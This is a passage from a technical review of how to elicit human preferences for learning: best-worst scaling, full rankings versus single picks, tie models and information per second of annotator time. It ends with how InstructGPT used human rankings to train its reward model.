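These studies show that shrinking estimates do not prove carelessness, but they leave open whether real people answer carefully. Separating carelessness from a poorly fitting model requires changing the question while keeping the options and the model the same, as Huls and colleagues did. If a poorly fitting model were the only problem, all three of their groups should have given the same results. The much lower consistency of the "worst" choices must therefore come largely from the way people answered that question.

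There is less reason to suspect carelessness in the ranking group. When Huls and colleagues assumed that people had the same preferences for their first and second choices, the second choice looked about 1.3 times as noisy as the first. In Yan and Yoo's simulation, the difference was larger, 1.5 times, even though the simulated people didn't become less careful. The two figures come from different settings, but they show that a difference of this size can arise without carelessness.

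If people give more reliable answers when they compare their low-ranked items separately, that alone doesn't show that they ranked those items carelessly. Even the perfectly consistent people in the table give clearer answers to direct comparisons than in the lower places of their rankings. To detect carelessness, we would have to find a larger difference than a model with realistic errors predicts.

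### Dealing with noisy lower places

One remedy is to give each place its own noise level, as Hausman and Ruud did. In the Plackett-Luce formula, this means multiplying the scores by a factor $\lambda_j$ for the jth pick:

$$P(r_1,\dots,r_K)=\prod_{j=1}^{K-1}\frac{e^{\lambda_j s_{r_j}}}{e^{\lambda_j s_{r_j}}+\dots+e^{\lambda_j s_{r_K}}},\qquad \lambda_1=1.$$

A value of $\lambda_j$ below 1 means more noise. If items B and C have weights of 2 and 1 and $\lambda_2$ is 0.5, B beats C for second place 59% of the time instead of 67%. The learner can estimate these factors and the scores together from the data, so it relies less on places that look unreliable.

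This adjustment works whether or not people are careless, but it does not show which explanation is right. It also corrects only for a change in the amount of noise, so it will not fix the problem if people use different criteria for their first and second choices, as the results from Huls and colleagues suggest they do.

Researchers can discard the lower places and analyse only the first places, but this can waste a lot of information. In Yan and Yoo's simulations with 500 people, five options and normally distributed errors, using the full rankings instead of only first places reduced the random error by almost half. Achieving the same reduction with first places alone would take about 3.5 times as many people.

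The bias from keeping the lower places matters more for predicting choice probabilities than for comparing the importance of features. In the same simulation, the estimated effects of the options' three features all shrank by about the same proportion, from 1.10 to 0.90, so their relative importance stayed about the same. But in the three-option example with normal errors, the logit model fitted to full rankings predicts that 9.3% of people will choose the weak option, when the true figure is 6.7%.

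A learner can also change the assumption about errors. The probit model allows for the dependence between places that the logit model ignores, though it takes more computation. *Semiparametric estimation of the random utility model with rank-ordered choice data* (Yan and Yoo, 2019) develops a method that does not assume a particular error curve and, with full rankings, lets the amount of noise vary between options. Its main drawback is that halving the error of its estimates takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for a standard method.

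Keeping only the top places would also discard last place, which was more stable than the middle places in the study of life values. If the middle places are too unstable, a project can keep only the top and bottom of each ranking, or ask annotators to pick only the best and worst items.

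## Questions between picking one and ranking all

Annotators can also be asked for more than a single pick but less than a full ranking. For example, they can name the best and worst items, rank the best two, or pick the best two without ranking them. The table compares these questions for a set of four items.

| Query | Possible answers | Ceiling | Pairs settled | Worth, Gumbel errors | Worth, normal errors |
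|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 4 | 2 bits | 3 of 6 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Best two, unordered | 6 | 2.6 | 4 of 6 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Best two, in order | 12 | 3.6 | 5 of 6 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Best and worst | 12 | 3.6 | 5 of 6 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Full ranking | 24 | 4.6 | 6 of 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 |

If A is the best of four items and D is the worst, then A beats the other three, and B and C both beat D. Only the order of B and C remains unknown. For K items, a best-worst answer settles 2K − 3 pairs. (*Taboo language across the globe* gives 2(K − 1), which counts the best-worst pair twice.) With three items this is a full ranking, but with ten it covers only 17 of the 45 pairs.

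"Worth" again means the equivalent number of separate pairwise comparisons for nearly equal items. The calculation assumes that annotators form one impression of each item and use it for the whole answer. A best-worst answer then gives over 90% of the information in a full ranking for four items, and about 70% for eight. If annotators instead choose the worst item by the reversed logit rule, the value of 3.6 for Gumbel errors drops to 2.8.

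### Scoring best-worst answers

*Best-worst scaling*, which Jordan Louviere developed in 1991, turns many best-worst answers into a score for each item. The usual score, as in the study of life values, is the number of picks as best minus the number of picks as worst, divided by the number of times the item appeared. Scores range from −1 to 1. If annotators see an item 80 times and pick it as best 60 times and as worst 4 times, it scores 0.70. Researchers use the method for qualities that are hard to put a number on. For example, *Sycophantic Praise (2026)* used 718 best-worst answers about sets of four sentences to measure how intense the praise in each sentence was.

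This formula doesn't account for how strong the other items in each set were. An item that happens to appear with strong items gets too low a score, so projects try to balance the sets. They can also fit a choice model, which takes the other items into account.

### Best-worst answers compared with ratings

In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) asked crowdworkers how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were. They collected 64,140 answers on a nine-point rating scale (20 per term) and the same number with best-worst scaling (ten for each of 6,414 sets of four terms).

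They then split the answers at random into two halves, used each half to score the terms, and correlated the two orders. This correlation, called *split-half reliability*, was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best-worst scaling needed only 30% as many answers as ratings did to reach 0.95.

The difference was largest for complicated phrases. For positive phrases that contain a negation, such as "nothing wrong", reliability was 0.79 with best-worst scaling and only 0.17 with ratings. People also used the rating scale inconsistently. When the same person rated a term twice, the two ratings differed 37% of the time, by an average of 1.27 points.

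However, a best-worst query requires more reading than a rating, because it shows four terms instead of one. To reach a reliability of 0.95, best-worst scaling needed three answers for every term in the collection, while ratings needed ten. Annotators therefore had to read 12 terms with best-worst scaling for every 10 with ratings. Best-worst scaling saves time only if a query takes less than about 3.3 times as long as a rating. Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not measure this.

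*The Viability of Best-worst Scaling and Categorical Data Label Annotation Tasks* (Glenn, Jacobs and colleagues, 2022) compared times on a different task. Four linguists looked for implicit bias in 107 sentences from workplace messages. They took about 25 seconds to label a sentence and 60 seconds to answer a best-worst query about four sentences, or 2.4 times as long. The whole best-worst task took about 4.5 times as long as labelling, because there were more queries than sentences. If the ratio of 2.4 also held for the sentiment task, best-worst scaling would reach a reliability of 0.95 in about 28% less time than ratings.

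Best-worst scaling also did well with images. In *Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions*, Burton, Burton and colleagues (2019) had 389 people judge the attractiveness of 30 faces using both best-worst scaling and ratings. The average scores from the two methods had a correlation of 0.99. But when each person later ranked six sets of three faces, that person's best-worst scores predicted the rankings better than their ratings did. This test may favour best-worst scaling because ranking also involves comparison.

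The researchers therefore ran a second experiment without a ranking task, in which 332 people judged how distinctive the faces were in two sessions at least three days apart. Best-worst scores were again more consistent. In both experiments, participants answered 30 queries with either method, but each best-worst query showed five faces instead of one.

The advantage of best-worst queries over rating scales depends on how similar the items are. In *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021) asked workers how accurately four AI systems had summarised news articles. For one collection of articles, split-half reliability was 0.88 with best-worst queries and 0.46 with a five-point scale. For the other, it was 0.90 with best-worst queries and 0.93 with the scale. These figures are rough because each correlation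 covers only four systems.

In the first collection, the summaries were similar in quality and many received a 4 or 5. Tang and colleagues suggest that best-worst queries helped because annotators had to choose between summaries they might otherwise have rated equally. In the second collection, the differences were larger and easier to express on a scale. When annotators also used a three-point scale to rate how far apart the best and worst summaries were, the reliability of best-worst answers rose to 0.92 and 0.93.

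Rating scales can be very reliable too. Mohammad's *Obtaining Reliable Human Ratings of Valence, Arousal, and Dominance* used best-worst scaling to score about 20,000 words for how positive, active and dominant their meanings are. His *NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (2025) added about 35,000 words and phrases using a seven-point scale. Split-half reliability for these was between 0.96 and 0.98, with only about eight ratings per term. The two studies scored different terms, so this does not show that the seven-point scale is better than best-worst scaling.

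Ratings also make it easier to add items later. A best-worst score gives an item's position relative to the others in its collection. Glenn and colleagues point out that adding a second collection therefore requires a new round of queries that mixes old and new items.

Best-worst queries can become too expensive when a project needs a detailed order of a large collection. *Baby Bear* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tried to produce such an order for product reviews. Annotators picked the most positive and most negative of four reviews, then judged the other reviews against those two. This divided the collection into a top, middle and bottom group, and the process was repeated within each group. Four rounds can produce up to 81 groups. The resulting order was good, but *Baby Bear* considered the method too expensive for large collections and recommended a simple slider instead.

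### Asking for the best few

A top-m query suits projects where the best items matter most, such as drawing up a shortlist, because it finds a near-best item with only about 1/m as many answers as a single-pick query needs. For four items, a top-2 query and a best-worst query have the same ceiling and settle the same number of pairs. The top-2 query leaves the order of the bottom two unknown, which hardly matters if the goal is to find the best item. The best-worst query leaves the order of the middle two unknown, and these are often the hardest to compare. The best-worst query is more useful when the learner needs a score for every item.

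The best two items can also serve as reference points. *Stability of Ranking-dependent Pair-wise Comparison Patterns in the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Tsyganok, Kadenko and Andriichuk, 2026) studies ways to reduce the number of comparisons experts make in decision analysis. One method compares every option with the best and second-best, and another compares every option with the best and worst. With ten options, either method takes 17 comparisons instead of the 45 needed to compare every pair.

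If a project does not need the best items in order, it can ask annotators for an *unordered subset*. Marking the best m of K items gives the order of m(K − m) pairs, because every marked item ranks above every unmarked one. With four nearly equal items and Gumbel errors, marking the best two gives as much information as 2.7 pairwise comparisons, almost as much as the 2.8 from also putting those two in order.

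Unordered subsets are also useful for a first sorting of a large collection. In *The Hubble Image Similarity Project (2025)*, reviewers compared space telescope images with a reference image. In the first phase, they could mark all the images that looked similar, which identified likely neighbours. In later phases, they picked the single most similar image to distinguish between those neighbours, and the last phase concentrated on close matches.

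### Choosing similar images from a grid

In *Cost-Effective HITs for Relative Similarity Comparisons*, Wilber, Kwak and Belongie (2014) measured how much time and money unordered subsets can save. They wanted to map 100 food images so that foods that taste similar are close together. The usual method is to ask whether food A tastes more like B or C, but 100 foods allow 485,100 such questions.

In one study, Mechanical Turk workers saw a reference image of a food beside a grid of K others and chose the m foods that tasted most similar to it. Choosing 4 of 16 gives 4 × 12 = 48 comparisons on one screen, one for each pair of a chosen and an unchosen food. Workers completed 14,088 grids for $158.30, which produced 189,519 different comparisons, or 39% of all possible ones. Collecting that many comparisons one at a time would have cost about $2,628.

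The next table shows some of the study's results. The error is the share of comparisons on which a map fitted to $1 of answers disagrees with a reference map fitted to all the grid data. Guessing would give an error of 0.5. The "worth" column repeats the earlier calculation for nearly equal items and Gumbel errors, and is not from the study.

| Question | Comparisons | Worth | Median time | Error after $1 | Hourly pay |
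|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single comparison | 1 | 1 | not measured | 0.477 | not measured |
| 1 of 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 3.57 s | 0.468 | $10.09 |
| 2 of 4 | 4 | 2.7 | 3.45 s | 0.369 | $10.45 |
| 1 of 16 | 15 | 1.9 | 6.72 s | 0.413 | $5.36 |
| 4 of 8 | 16 | 6.4 | 7.65 s | 0.273 | $4.71 |
| 4 of 16 | 48 | 7.4 | 9.59 s | 0.231 | $3.76 |

Choosing 4 of 16 gave the best map for the money. A map from this grid cost $0.75, while a map of similar quality from single comparisons cost $5.00. Since every screen cost the same, one grid answer replaced about 6.7 single comparisons. Each grid answer yielded 48 comparisons, so each of those was worth about a seventh of one collected separately.

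Wilber and colleagues found the same pattern even in simulations where workers never made mistakes. They attribute it to uneven coverage, because workers more often choose images that are close to many others. With real workers, a single mistake can also cause errors in several comparisons from the same answer, which probably contributes to the pattern.

The number of comparisons is therefore a poor guide to how useful a grid is. Choosing 1 of 16 gives 15 comparisons and choosing 4 of 8 gives 16, but the errors were 0.413 for the first and 0.273 for the second. In the table, the error falls steadily as the worth rises.

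The researchers drew the single comparisons from the reference map because collecting enough of them from workers was too expensive. These answers always agreed with the map used to judge them, which gave single comparisons an advantage. But the reference map came from grid answers, so it may have favoured the grids.

Low pay accounts for part of the saving. Workers received one cent per screen whatever its size, so the median worker earned $10.09 an hour choosing 1 of 4 and $3.76 choosing 4 of 16. Paying $10.09 an hour for the large grid would raise the cost of the map from $0.75 to about $2.00, which is still well below $5.00 but would reduce the saving from a factor of 6.7 to about 2.5.

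Wilber and colleagues received no complaints, but they warn that the best workers may avoid tasks that pay less than $6 an hour. They advise using the largest grid that lets workers earn at least this much and asking them to choose half the images, which gives the most comparisons for a given grid size. Paying more per screen would also allow larger grids.

### Ties and "cannot decide"

All these questions can force people to distinguish between items that seem equal to them. Some researchers therefore allow ties. *Sampling Humans for Optimizing Preferences in Coloring Artwork (2019)* let people answer that two options were equivalent, because even experts sometimes cannot tell which they prefer. Allowing ties raises the number of possible rankings of four items from 24 to 75.

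The learner then needs a model that includes ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties (2024)* describes two extensions of the Bradley-Terry model. One of them, which Davidson proposed in 1970, can be written as

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{w_i}{w_i+w_j+\nu\sqrt{w_iw_j}},\qquad P(\text{tie})=\frac{\nu\sqrt{w_iw_j}}{w_i+w_j+\nu\sqrt{w_iw_j}} .$$

The parameter ν controls how common ties are, and ν = 0 gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. If ν = 1, two equal items tie a third of the time. At the same ν, items with weights 4 and 1 tie 29% of the time, while the better one wins 57% of the time and the worse one 14%.

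Suppose that people who would have reported a tie toss a coin when they have to choose. The better item then wins 71% of the time instead of the 80% that Bradley-Terry predicts for weights of 4 and 1. A learner that does not account for the coin tosses would estimate a ratio of 2.5 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, so forced choices would make the items look more similar than they are.

Whether to offer a tie option depends on how people answer without one. For nearly equal items and ν = 1, a learner needs 50% more answers if people toss a coin than if they can report ties. But if people have a slight preference and their forced answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, a tie option hides that preference, and the learner needs 50% more answers with the option than without it. Tang and colleagues found that forced choices were more reliable than ratings when the summaries were similar, which suggests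 that people can have such slight preferences.

In a ranking, ties can make a careful person look inconsistent. Suppose someone ranks ten items twice and is sure of every place except the middle four, where the items seem equal. If they order those four items at random each time, the average Kendall's tau between the two rankings is 0.87 instead of 1. People may also leave tied items in the order they appeared on screen, so the starting order should be random.

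Best-worst scaling forces a choice in each query but allows ties in the final scores. In Liang and colleagues' study of life values, each participant's ten values had only about seven distinct scores on average, and about two values per participant were never picked as best or worst. Some of these ties may reflect indifference, while others probably arose because each value appeared only six times.

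Forced choices do the most harm when the quality being judged is rare. In the study by Glenn and colleagues, the company's annotators saw bias in only 452 of 4,224 sentences. About 64% of random sets of four from such a collection would contain no biased sentence, so annotators would have to invent a difference. The researchers avoided most of this problem by selecting sentences that at least one annotator had flagged. A "none of these" option would be another solution.

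"Cannot decide" can mean that two items are equally good, that each is better in a different way, or that the annotator does not know enough to judge. Only the first is evidence that the items' scores are close, so a project should offer separate answers for these cases. There is little evidence on how well models that allow for ties work with real annotators. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties (2024)* found that such a model improved reward learning, but it had no preference data in which human annotators had marked ties.

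## Choosing the question by information per second

To weigh the information in an answer against the effort it takes, Martín-Urcelay and colleagues divide a query's expected information gain, I, by its expected cost:

$$R=\frac{I}{\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}]}.$$

If the cost is the annotator's time, R is the *information rate* in bits per second.

### The break-even rule

Ranking has the higher rate when

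$$\frac{I_{\text{rank}}}{I_{\text{pick}}}>\frac{t_{\text{rank}}}{t_{\text{pick}}}.$$

Ranking is more efficient than picking if it increases the information by a larger factor than the time. For four words, the fitted times are 17.32 seconds for a ranking and 6.53 seconds for a pick, so a ranking has to provide at least 2.65 times as much information.

The table compares the ratio of times with the ratio of gains in two extreme cases, calculated from the ceilings and comparison values given earlier. In the first case, annotators make no errors and label their pick or place the bar. In the second, they compare nearly equal items, with Gumbel errors and no labels.

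| K | Ratio of times | Ratio of gains, no errors | Ratio of gains, nearly equal items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.61 | 1.29 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2.19 | 1.77 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 2.65 | 2.30 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 3.03 | 2.86 | 3.40 |
| 6 | 3.36 | 3.43 | 4.26 |
| 8 | 3.86 | 4.62 | 6.04 |
| 10 | 4.25 | 5.84 | 7.86 |

Ranking has the higher rate with six or more words in the first case and five or more in the second. The times include adding the label or bar, so the last column is only a rough guide for projects that skip them.

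### How the program learned from simulated annotators

To find out how many queries a learner needs in practice, Martín-Urcelay and colleagues ran simulations based on real human scores. Each word in their collection has an average positivity score and a variance, which measures how much people disagree about it. When a word appeared in a query, the simulation drew a score from a normal distribution with that average and variance. It then picked the word with the highest score or ranked the words by score, depending on the query. For photographs, the simulation drew from the scores of 1 to 10 that members of an online photography community had given each picture.

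The program's estimate of the classifier θ is a normal distribution. Its mean μ is the current best guess, and its covariance matrix Σ describes the remaining uncertainty. When an annotator picks word i from a set S and gives it the label y, Bayes' rule says

$$P(\theta\mid\text{answer})\;\propto\;P(i\mid S,\theta)\;P(y\mid x_i,\theta)\;P(\theta),$$

where $x_i$ is the list of numbers that represents the word. The result is not exactly normal, so the program looks for a normal distribution close to it. For the label, the update to the uncertainty is

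$$\Sigma_{\text{new}}^{-1}=\Sigma_{\text{old}}^{-1}+\frac{\tanh(\xi/2)}{2\xi}\,w^2\,x_ix_i^{\top}.$$

Here w measures how sharply labels depend on a word's distance from the boundary, and ξ grows with the word's estimated distance and with the uncertainty about that distance. The fraction is at most 1/4 and shrinks as ξ grows, so the label of a word far from the boundary adds little information. Each label also reduces the uncertainty along only one direction, that of $x_i$, in a 301-dimensional space.

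For the pick, the program shifts its estimate so the chosen word scores higher relative to the others in the set. It alternates between the two updates until the estimate settles. It treats a ranking as a series of labelled picks, starting from the top.

For selection queries, the program chooses at random whether annotators pick the most positive or the most negative word, because choosing by information gain made little difference.

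The researchers ran every design ten times and measured accuracy as the share of test words that the program put on the correct side of the boundary. They meant to leave out neutral words such as "branch" and "mouth", but the condition printed in the paper would keep only those words, presumably because of a typing error.

### From queries to seconds

The next table shows what it took to reach 75% accuracy on the word task with sets of four. Each time is the number of queries multiplied by the fitted time per query.

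| Query | Random words | Time | Well-chosen words | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | over 2,000 | over 8,700 s | 1,310 | 5,725 s |
| Selection | about 700 | 4,570 s | 468 | 3,056 s |
| Ranking | 315 | 5,460 s | 191 | 3,308 s |

With well-chosen words, picking saves 47% of the labelling time and ranking saves 42%. Ranking is therefore slightly less efficient than picking, and the gap is wider with random words. Picking from random words is still faster than labelling well-chosen ones.

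An earlier study, *Enhancing Human-in-the-Loop Learning for Binary Sentiment Word Classification* by Martin-Urcelay, Rozell and Bloch, tested only labels and selections. They found that selection from random words needed 65% fewer queries than labelling, and argued that this made up for the extra effort of each query. They did not time anyone, but the later measurements support their argument, and the time saving is about 48%.

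Reaching 65% accuracy on the photograph task took 900 selections or 400 rankings, so ranking would be faster only if each ranking took less than 2.25 times as long as a selection. Nobody timed this task, but at the speeds of the word task, the selections would take about 98 minutes and the rankings about 115. To reach 63% accuracy, ranking needed 84% fewer queries than labelling, which would save 37% of the time at those speeds.

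### Why the rate and the time to a target can disagree

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues predict that ranking has a higher information rate than selection at every set size. But for sets of four, selection is slightly faster according to their own counts and times.

The two calculations can disagree because the target was accuracy, and the program can gain a lot of information about θ without changing which side of the boundary any test word falls on. If the target were a fixed number of bits, they would have to agree, because information gains add up over a series of queries and the time needed would equal the number of bits divided by the average rate.

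The estimated gains may also be wrong. Recalculating them after every answer would take too much computation, so the researchers averaged the ratios of the gains over a few starting points and rounds and treated them as constant. The program assumes that errors in the order and errors in the labels are independent, but in the simulations both come from the same score. A word that the annotator overrates moves up the order and is also more likely to get a positive label, and the program counts this as two pieces of evidence. This double counting probably affects ranking more because ranking labels every word in the set.

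However, the disagreement is small, since the times differ by only 8% and each count is an average of ten runs. The counts in the paper's text, 196 rankings and about 500 selections, differ slightly from those in its table and reduce the difference to 4%. Picking and ranking four words probably take about equally long.

The prediction for very small sets depends on the value of the labels. With two words, picking and ranking provide the same comparison, but a pick comes with one label and a ranking with two. Since ranking takes 1.61 times as long, it can yield more information per second only if a label is worth at least 1.6 times as much as the comparison, assuming their values add up. A label may be worth that much to a classifier that has to find a boundary.

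### The best set size

Given the measured times, ranking ten words, the largest set considered, yields the most information per second, according to Martín-Urcelay and colleagues. When annotators pick one word instead of ranking them all, the rate is highest with three words. After 1,000 queries, picking from ten words left about 20% less error than picking from two, but it takes twice as long. Over the same amount of time, picking from three reduced the error faster than picking from ten.

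The comparison values for nearly equal items explain this pattern. If a pick takes a fixed time f plus s seconds per item, the number of comparisons it is worth per second is

$$\frac{2(1-1/K)}{f+sK},\qquad\text{which is highest at}\qquad K=1+\sqrt{1+\frac{f}{s}} .$$

With the measured values of 4.01 and 0.63 seconds, the best size is 3.7, close to the paper's three. If each extra item adds more time than the fixed part of the query, pairs are best. For texts that take 30 seconds each to read, the formula gives a best size of 2.1. When the researchers tried invented response times, the best query changed to a selection from two words.

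If the time to rank items grows linearly with their number and people stay equally careful, longer rankings always have a higher rate by the same calculation. Any limit on length has to come from fatigue, carelessness or time growing faster than the number of items. Nobody in the word study ranked more than eight words, and the quadratic curve described earlier fits their times almost as well as a straight line. With that curve, the best size is seven or eight words in both of the extreme cases above.

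A project should therefore compare each question at its own best size. With the straight-line times, ranking eight words yields 14% more information per second than the best selection query if annotators make no errors, and 32% more for nearly equal items. These figures are more useful than the near-tie at four words, but neither margin is large.

### What the reported 57% saving refers to

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues report that choosing queries by information rate reduced learning time on the word task by more than 57% compared with active labelling, in which the program also chooses good words to ask about but asks only for labels. This is not a comparison between ranking and selection.

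The 57% figure doesn't match sets of four, where the savings are 47% and 42%, so it most likely refers to rankings of ten words. If the target was again 75% accuracy, a 57% saving means about 2,460 seconds of work, or 56 rankings of ten words at 43.8 seconds each. This is plausible because 191 rankings of four words are equivalent to 52 rankings of ten if the number of rankings falls in proportion to the information ceiling.

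The saving depends on the 43.8 seconds for ranking ten words, which nobody measured, and the 4.37 seconds for a plain label, which is probably an extrapolation too. The quadratic curve gives 51.7 seconds for the ranking, which would reduce the saving to about 49%. If people can label a single word in less than 2.3 seconds, labelling is faster than either picking from or ranking four words. At 1.9 seconds, it is also as fast as the 56 rankings of ten. A pilot that leaves out plain labels could therefore miss the fastest method.

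### If people rank less carefully or read more slowly

The simulated annotators never get tired or careless when ranking the lower places. If real rankings provide a fifth less information than the simulated ones, while picks are as informative as expected, the learner needs 25% more rankings.

| Query | Time as simulated | Time if rankings provide a fifth less |
|---|---|---|
| Label | 5,725 s | 5,725 s |
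| Selection from four | 3,056 s | 3,056 s |
| Ranking of four | 3,308 s | 4,135 s |
| Ranking of ten (implied by the 57%) | 2,460 s | 3,080 s |

Ranking four words now takes 35% longer than picking from four, but it still beats labelling. Ranking ten words no longer has any advantage over picking from four.

Carelessness that made errors only 12% larger would cause such a loss, because for nearly equal items the information in an answer falls with the square of the size of the errors. The loss could also come entirely from the lower places. If every place after the first were 1.3 times as noisy, as the second choice appeared to be in the survey by Huls and colleagues, a ranking of four nearly equal items would lose a quarter of its information.

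Small changes in timing can make ranking the better choice. For four words, ranking would yield as much information per second as picking if each ranking took 1.3 seconds less, which a better interface might achieve, or if each word took an extra quarter of a second to read. Even if rankings provide a fifth less information, an extra 1.2 seconds of reading per item is enough to make up for it, as long as people don't have to reread the items to rank them.

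The word task, timed with a single interface, is therefore a poor guide to other material. Real rankings can be worthwhile with pictures, as they were for Canal and colleagues' food maps.

### Subtracting the cost instead of dividing by it

Bıyık and colleagues instead have their robot choose the question with the highest value of I − c, where I is the question's information and c is a penalty for asking it. They prove that the robot should stop asking when even the best question has a negative value. The penalty can reflect the time an answer takes, how many similar questions the person has already seen, and how hard the question is to understand.

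If we score a question by subtracting seconds from bits, we have to choose how many bits to subtract per second, and this choice can change which question is best. Suppose annotators make no errors, so that a labelled pick from four words gives 3 bits and a ranking with a bar gives 6.9. If we subtract 0.2 bits per second, the pick scores 1.7 bits and the ranking 3.4. If we subtract 0.4, the pick scores 0.4 and the ranking slightly less than zero. Dividing bits by seconds doesn't require this choice, and it gives the pick the higher rate, 0.46 bits per second against 0.40.

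Dividing information by time suits a project that has a fixed number of annotator hours and can always ask another question. Subtracting a penalty for time is better when the number of questions is limited, such as when a robot can interrupt its owner only a few times a day. Both methods lead to the same best question if the penalty per second equals the highest available rate of information, since that is what the project gives up by using the second on something else.

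Choosing the best next question each time may not produce the best series of questions. Bıyık and colleagues prove that, when all questions take the same time, the robot needs at most about three times as many questions as the best possible series to get 95% of its information. This limit is on the number of questions, so it does not apply to total time when some questions take longer than others.

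### Cost-aware questions in robotics and voting

People can teach robots in several ways that differ in effort. In *INQUIRE* (2022), Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues wrote a program that could request a demonstration, a correction to one of the robot's movements, a choice between two movements, or a yes-or-no verdict on a single movement. When all four were assigned equal effort, the program usually requested a demonstration first and then mostly choices. When the researchers set the effort at 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a choice and 5 for a verdict, the program requested more verdicts.

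They chose these costs without timing anyone, and their simulated teacher always gave the best available answer. Their formula also divides the gain by the logarithm of the cost instead of the cost itself, so it penalises a demonstration only 1.9 times as heavily as a verdict, although the demonstration's cost is four times as high. A program that maximised information per unit of cost would choose the low-cost questions more often.

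The best question to ask can change as the robot learns. In a simulation in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), demonstrations provided a lot of information at first but soon added little, while comparisons provided information more slowly but gave more in the end. In the word study, the relative gains hardly changed, so switching questions partway through would help little.

The best type of question also depends on the annotator. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) shows that people's errors help determine whether a demonstration or a comparison is more informative. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) suggests adjusting the type of question during a project because people may make more errors as they get tired. The same reasoning would favour switching from rankings to picks late in a session if rankings get worse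 faster than picks do.

People may also fail to answer in the requested form, so the method in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) considers the probability that they will answer in that form, along with the gain and the cost. In an annotation project, the equivalent is the share of answers that pass quality checks. With the strict checks in the word study, the ratio of ranking time to picking time rose to 3.5. This is higher than any of the gain ratios for four words, so picking gives more information per second under those checks.

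In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025), participants took 27 seconds on average to answer a query about a robot's behaviour and 9 seconds to try out a behaviour themselves. But they tried out 73 behaviours and answered only 15 queries, so trying out behaviours took longer in total.

Giving feedback takes effort as well as time. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) compared workload ratings from people who answered preference queries with ratings from an earlier study in which people demonstrated a task by moving the robot's arm. The average rating for physical demand was 3.8 for the queries and 31.7 for the demonstrations, and there was no evidence that the queries took more mental work. The ratings came from different people in different studies, but the gap is too large to ignore, and measuring time alone would not have revealed it.

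In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), the robot asks a question when its uncertainty about the person's goal exceeds a penalty for interrupting them. The penalty is highest right after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum. Because uncertainty is only an upper limit on the information an answer can provide, the robot may interrupt with a question that resolves very little.

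Voting researchers have the same problem when they ask people to sort candidates under a limited budget. *Query-Based Committee Selection* (2026) treats the cost function as an essential part of the model because it can determine which strategy looks efficient. The results for words support this, since changing only the response times changed the best query from ranking ten words to choosing between two.

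### A pilot for a new task

Because the answer depends so much on the material, a project should run a small test before committing to one question:

1. **Time both questions.** Use the real items and interface, give each person both questions in random order, and include several set sizes, such as three, five and eight. Use the mean time, since the project also pays for slow answers, and include the time spent on rejected ones. If times vary as much as in the word study, 100 answers to each question at a given size give the ratio of times with a standard error of about 8%.
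2. **Repeat some queries.** Show the same items again later in a new screen order. Someone who gives the same answer to a pair 80% of the time picks their usual favourite about 89% of the time. Then fit one set of scores to all the answers, with a separate noise level for picks and for each place in a ranking. If the goal is an average opinion, give the same sets to several people too, because disagreement between them also counts as noise.
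3. **Calculate the gain.** For nearly equal items, divide the comparison values given earlier by the square of the relative size of the errors. For other items, simulate answers from the fitted model and use the information gain formula.
4. **Compare the rates.** Divide each gain by the mean time and compare the best set size for picking with the best set size for ranking.
5. **Test the result.** Train one model on the picks and another on the rankings, using the same number of annotator hours for each, and check which predicts new answers better. This matters because the rate and the time to a target can disagree.

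Suppose a pilot with short texts finds that picking the best of four takes 60 seconds, ranking all four takes 90, and errors are 20% larger in rankings. For nearly equal items, the ratio of information gains drops from 2.56 to 1.78, because 1.2 squared is 1.44. This is still above the ratio of times, 1.5, so the project should ask for rankings. If people had to reread the texts and a ranking took 120 seconds, the ratio of times would be 2 and picking would be better.

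A pilot can also help set the total number of queries. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) describes a test for a project in which experts compared 50 paintings per category. An AI model first judged all 1,225 possible pairs. Scores based on a random half of these judgements had a rank correlation of 0.986 with scores based on all of them, so the project asked its experts for only 612 pairs. The correlation is somewhat inflated because the full set includes that half, and human experts may be less consistent than the model. Repeating the test on the first few hundred human answers would be safer.

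A project that only needs the best item can stop asking questions when more answers are unlikely to improve the choice much. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) describes a method that updates its ranking after every answer and lets the user set how large a loss they would accept from choosing a worse option. In simulations, this stopping rule substantially reduced the number of questions when the underlying model was reasonably accurate.

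## Collecting preferences to train and compare generative models

Developers ask people to compare the text, images or video that generative models produce, either to train a reward model or to find out which of several models people like best. These outputs usually take much longer to read or watch than a single word, so the trade-off between picking the best and ranking them all differs from that in the word study.

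### How InstructGPT used rankings

InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following language model, is the best-known example of a model trained on human rankings. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had about 40 contractors rank four to nine responses to each prompt. They chose this format to collect comparisons faster, since ranking nine responses gives the order of 36 pairs. The reward model's training data covered 33,000 prompts.

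Before ranking the responses, the contractors rated each one from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. Because they had already studied each response, ranking them probably added little work.

The researchers broke each ranking into pairs. At first they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, but the reward model overfitted, meaning it memorised the training examples and did worse on new ones. A response from a set of nine appears in eight pairs, so a single pass through the shuffled data updated the model on the same text up to eight times. They solved the problem by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. This also saved computation, because the model had to score each response only once.

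Their formula divides the total for each prompt by its number of pairs, which apparently gives a ranking of nine responses the same weight as a ranking of four. For nearly equal responses, the most efficient weighting would give the ranking of nine three times as much weight. Counting every pair equally would give it six times as much, which is too much.

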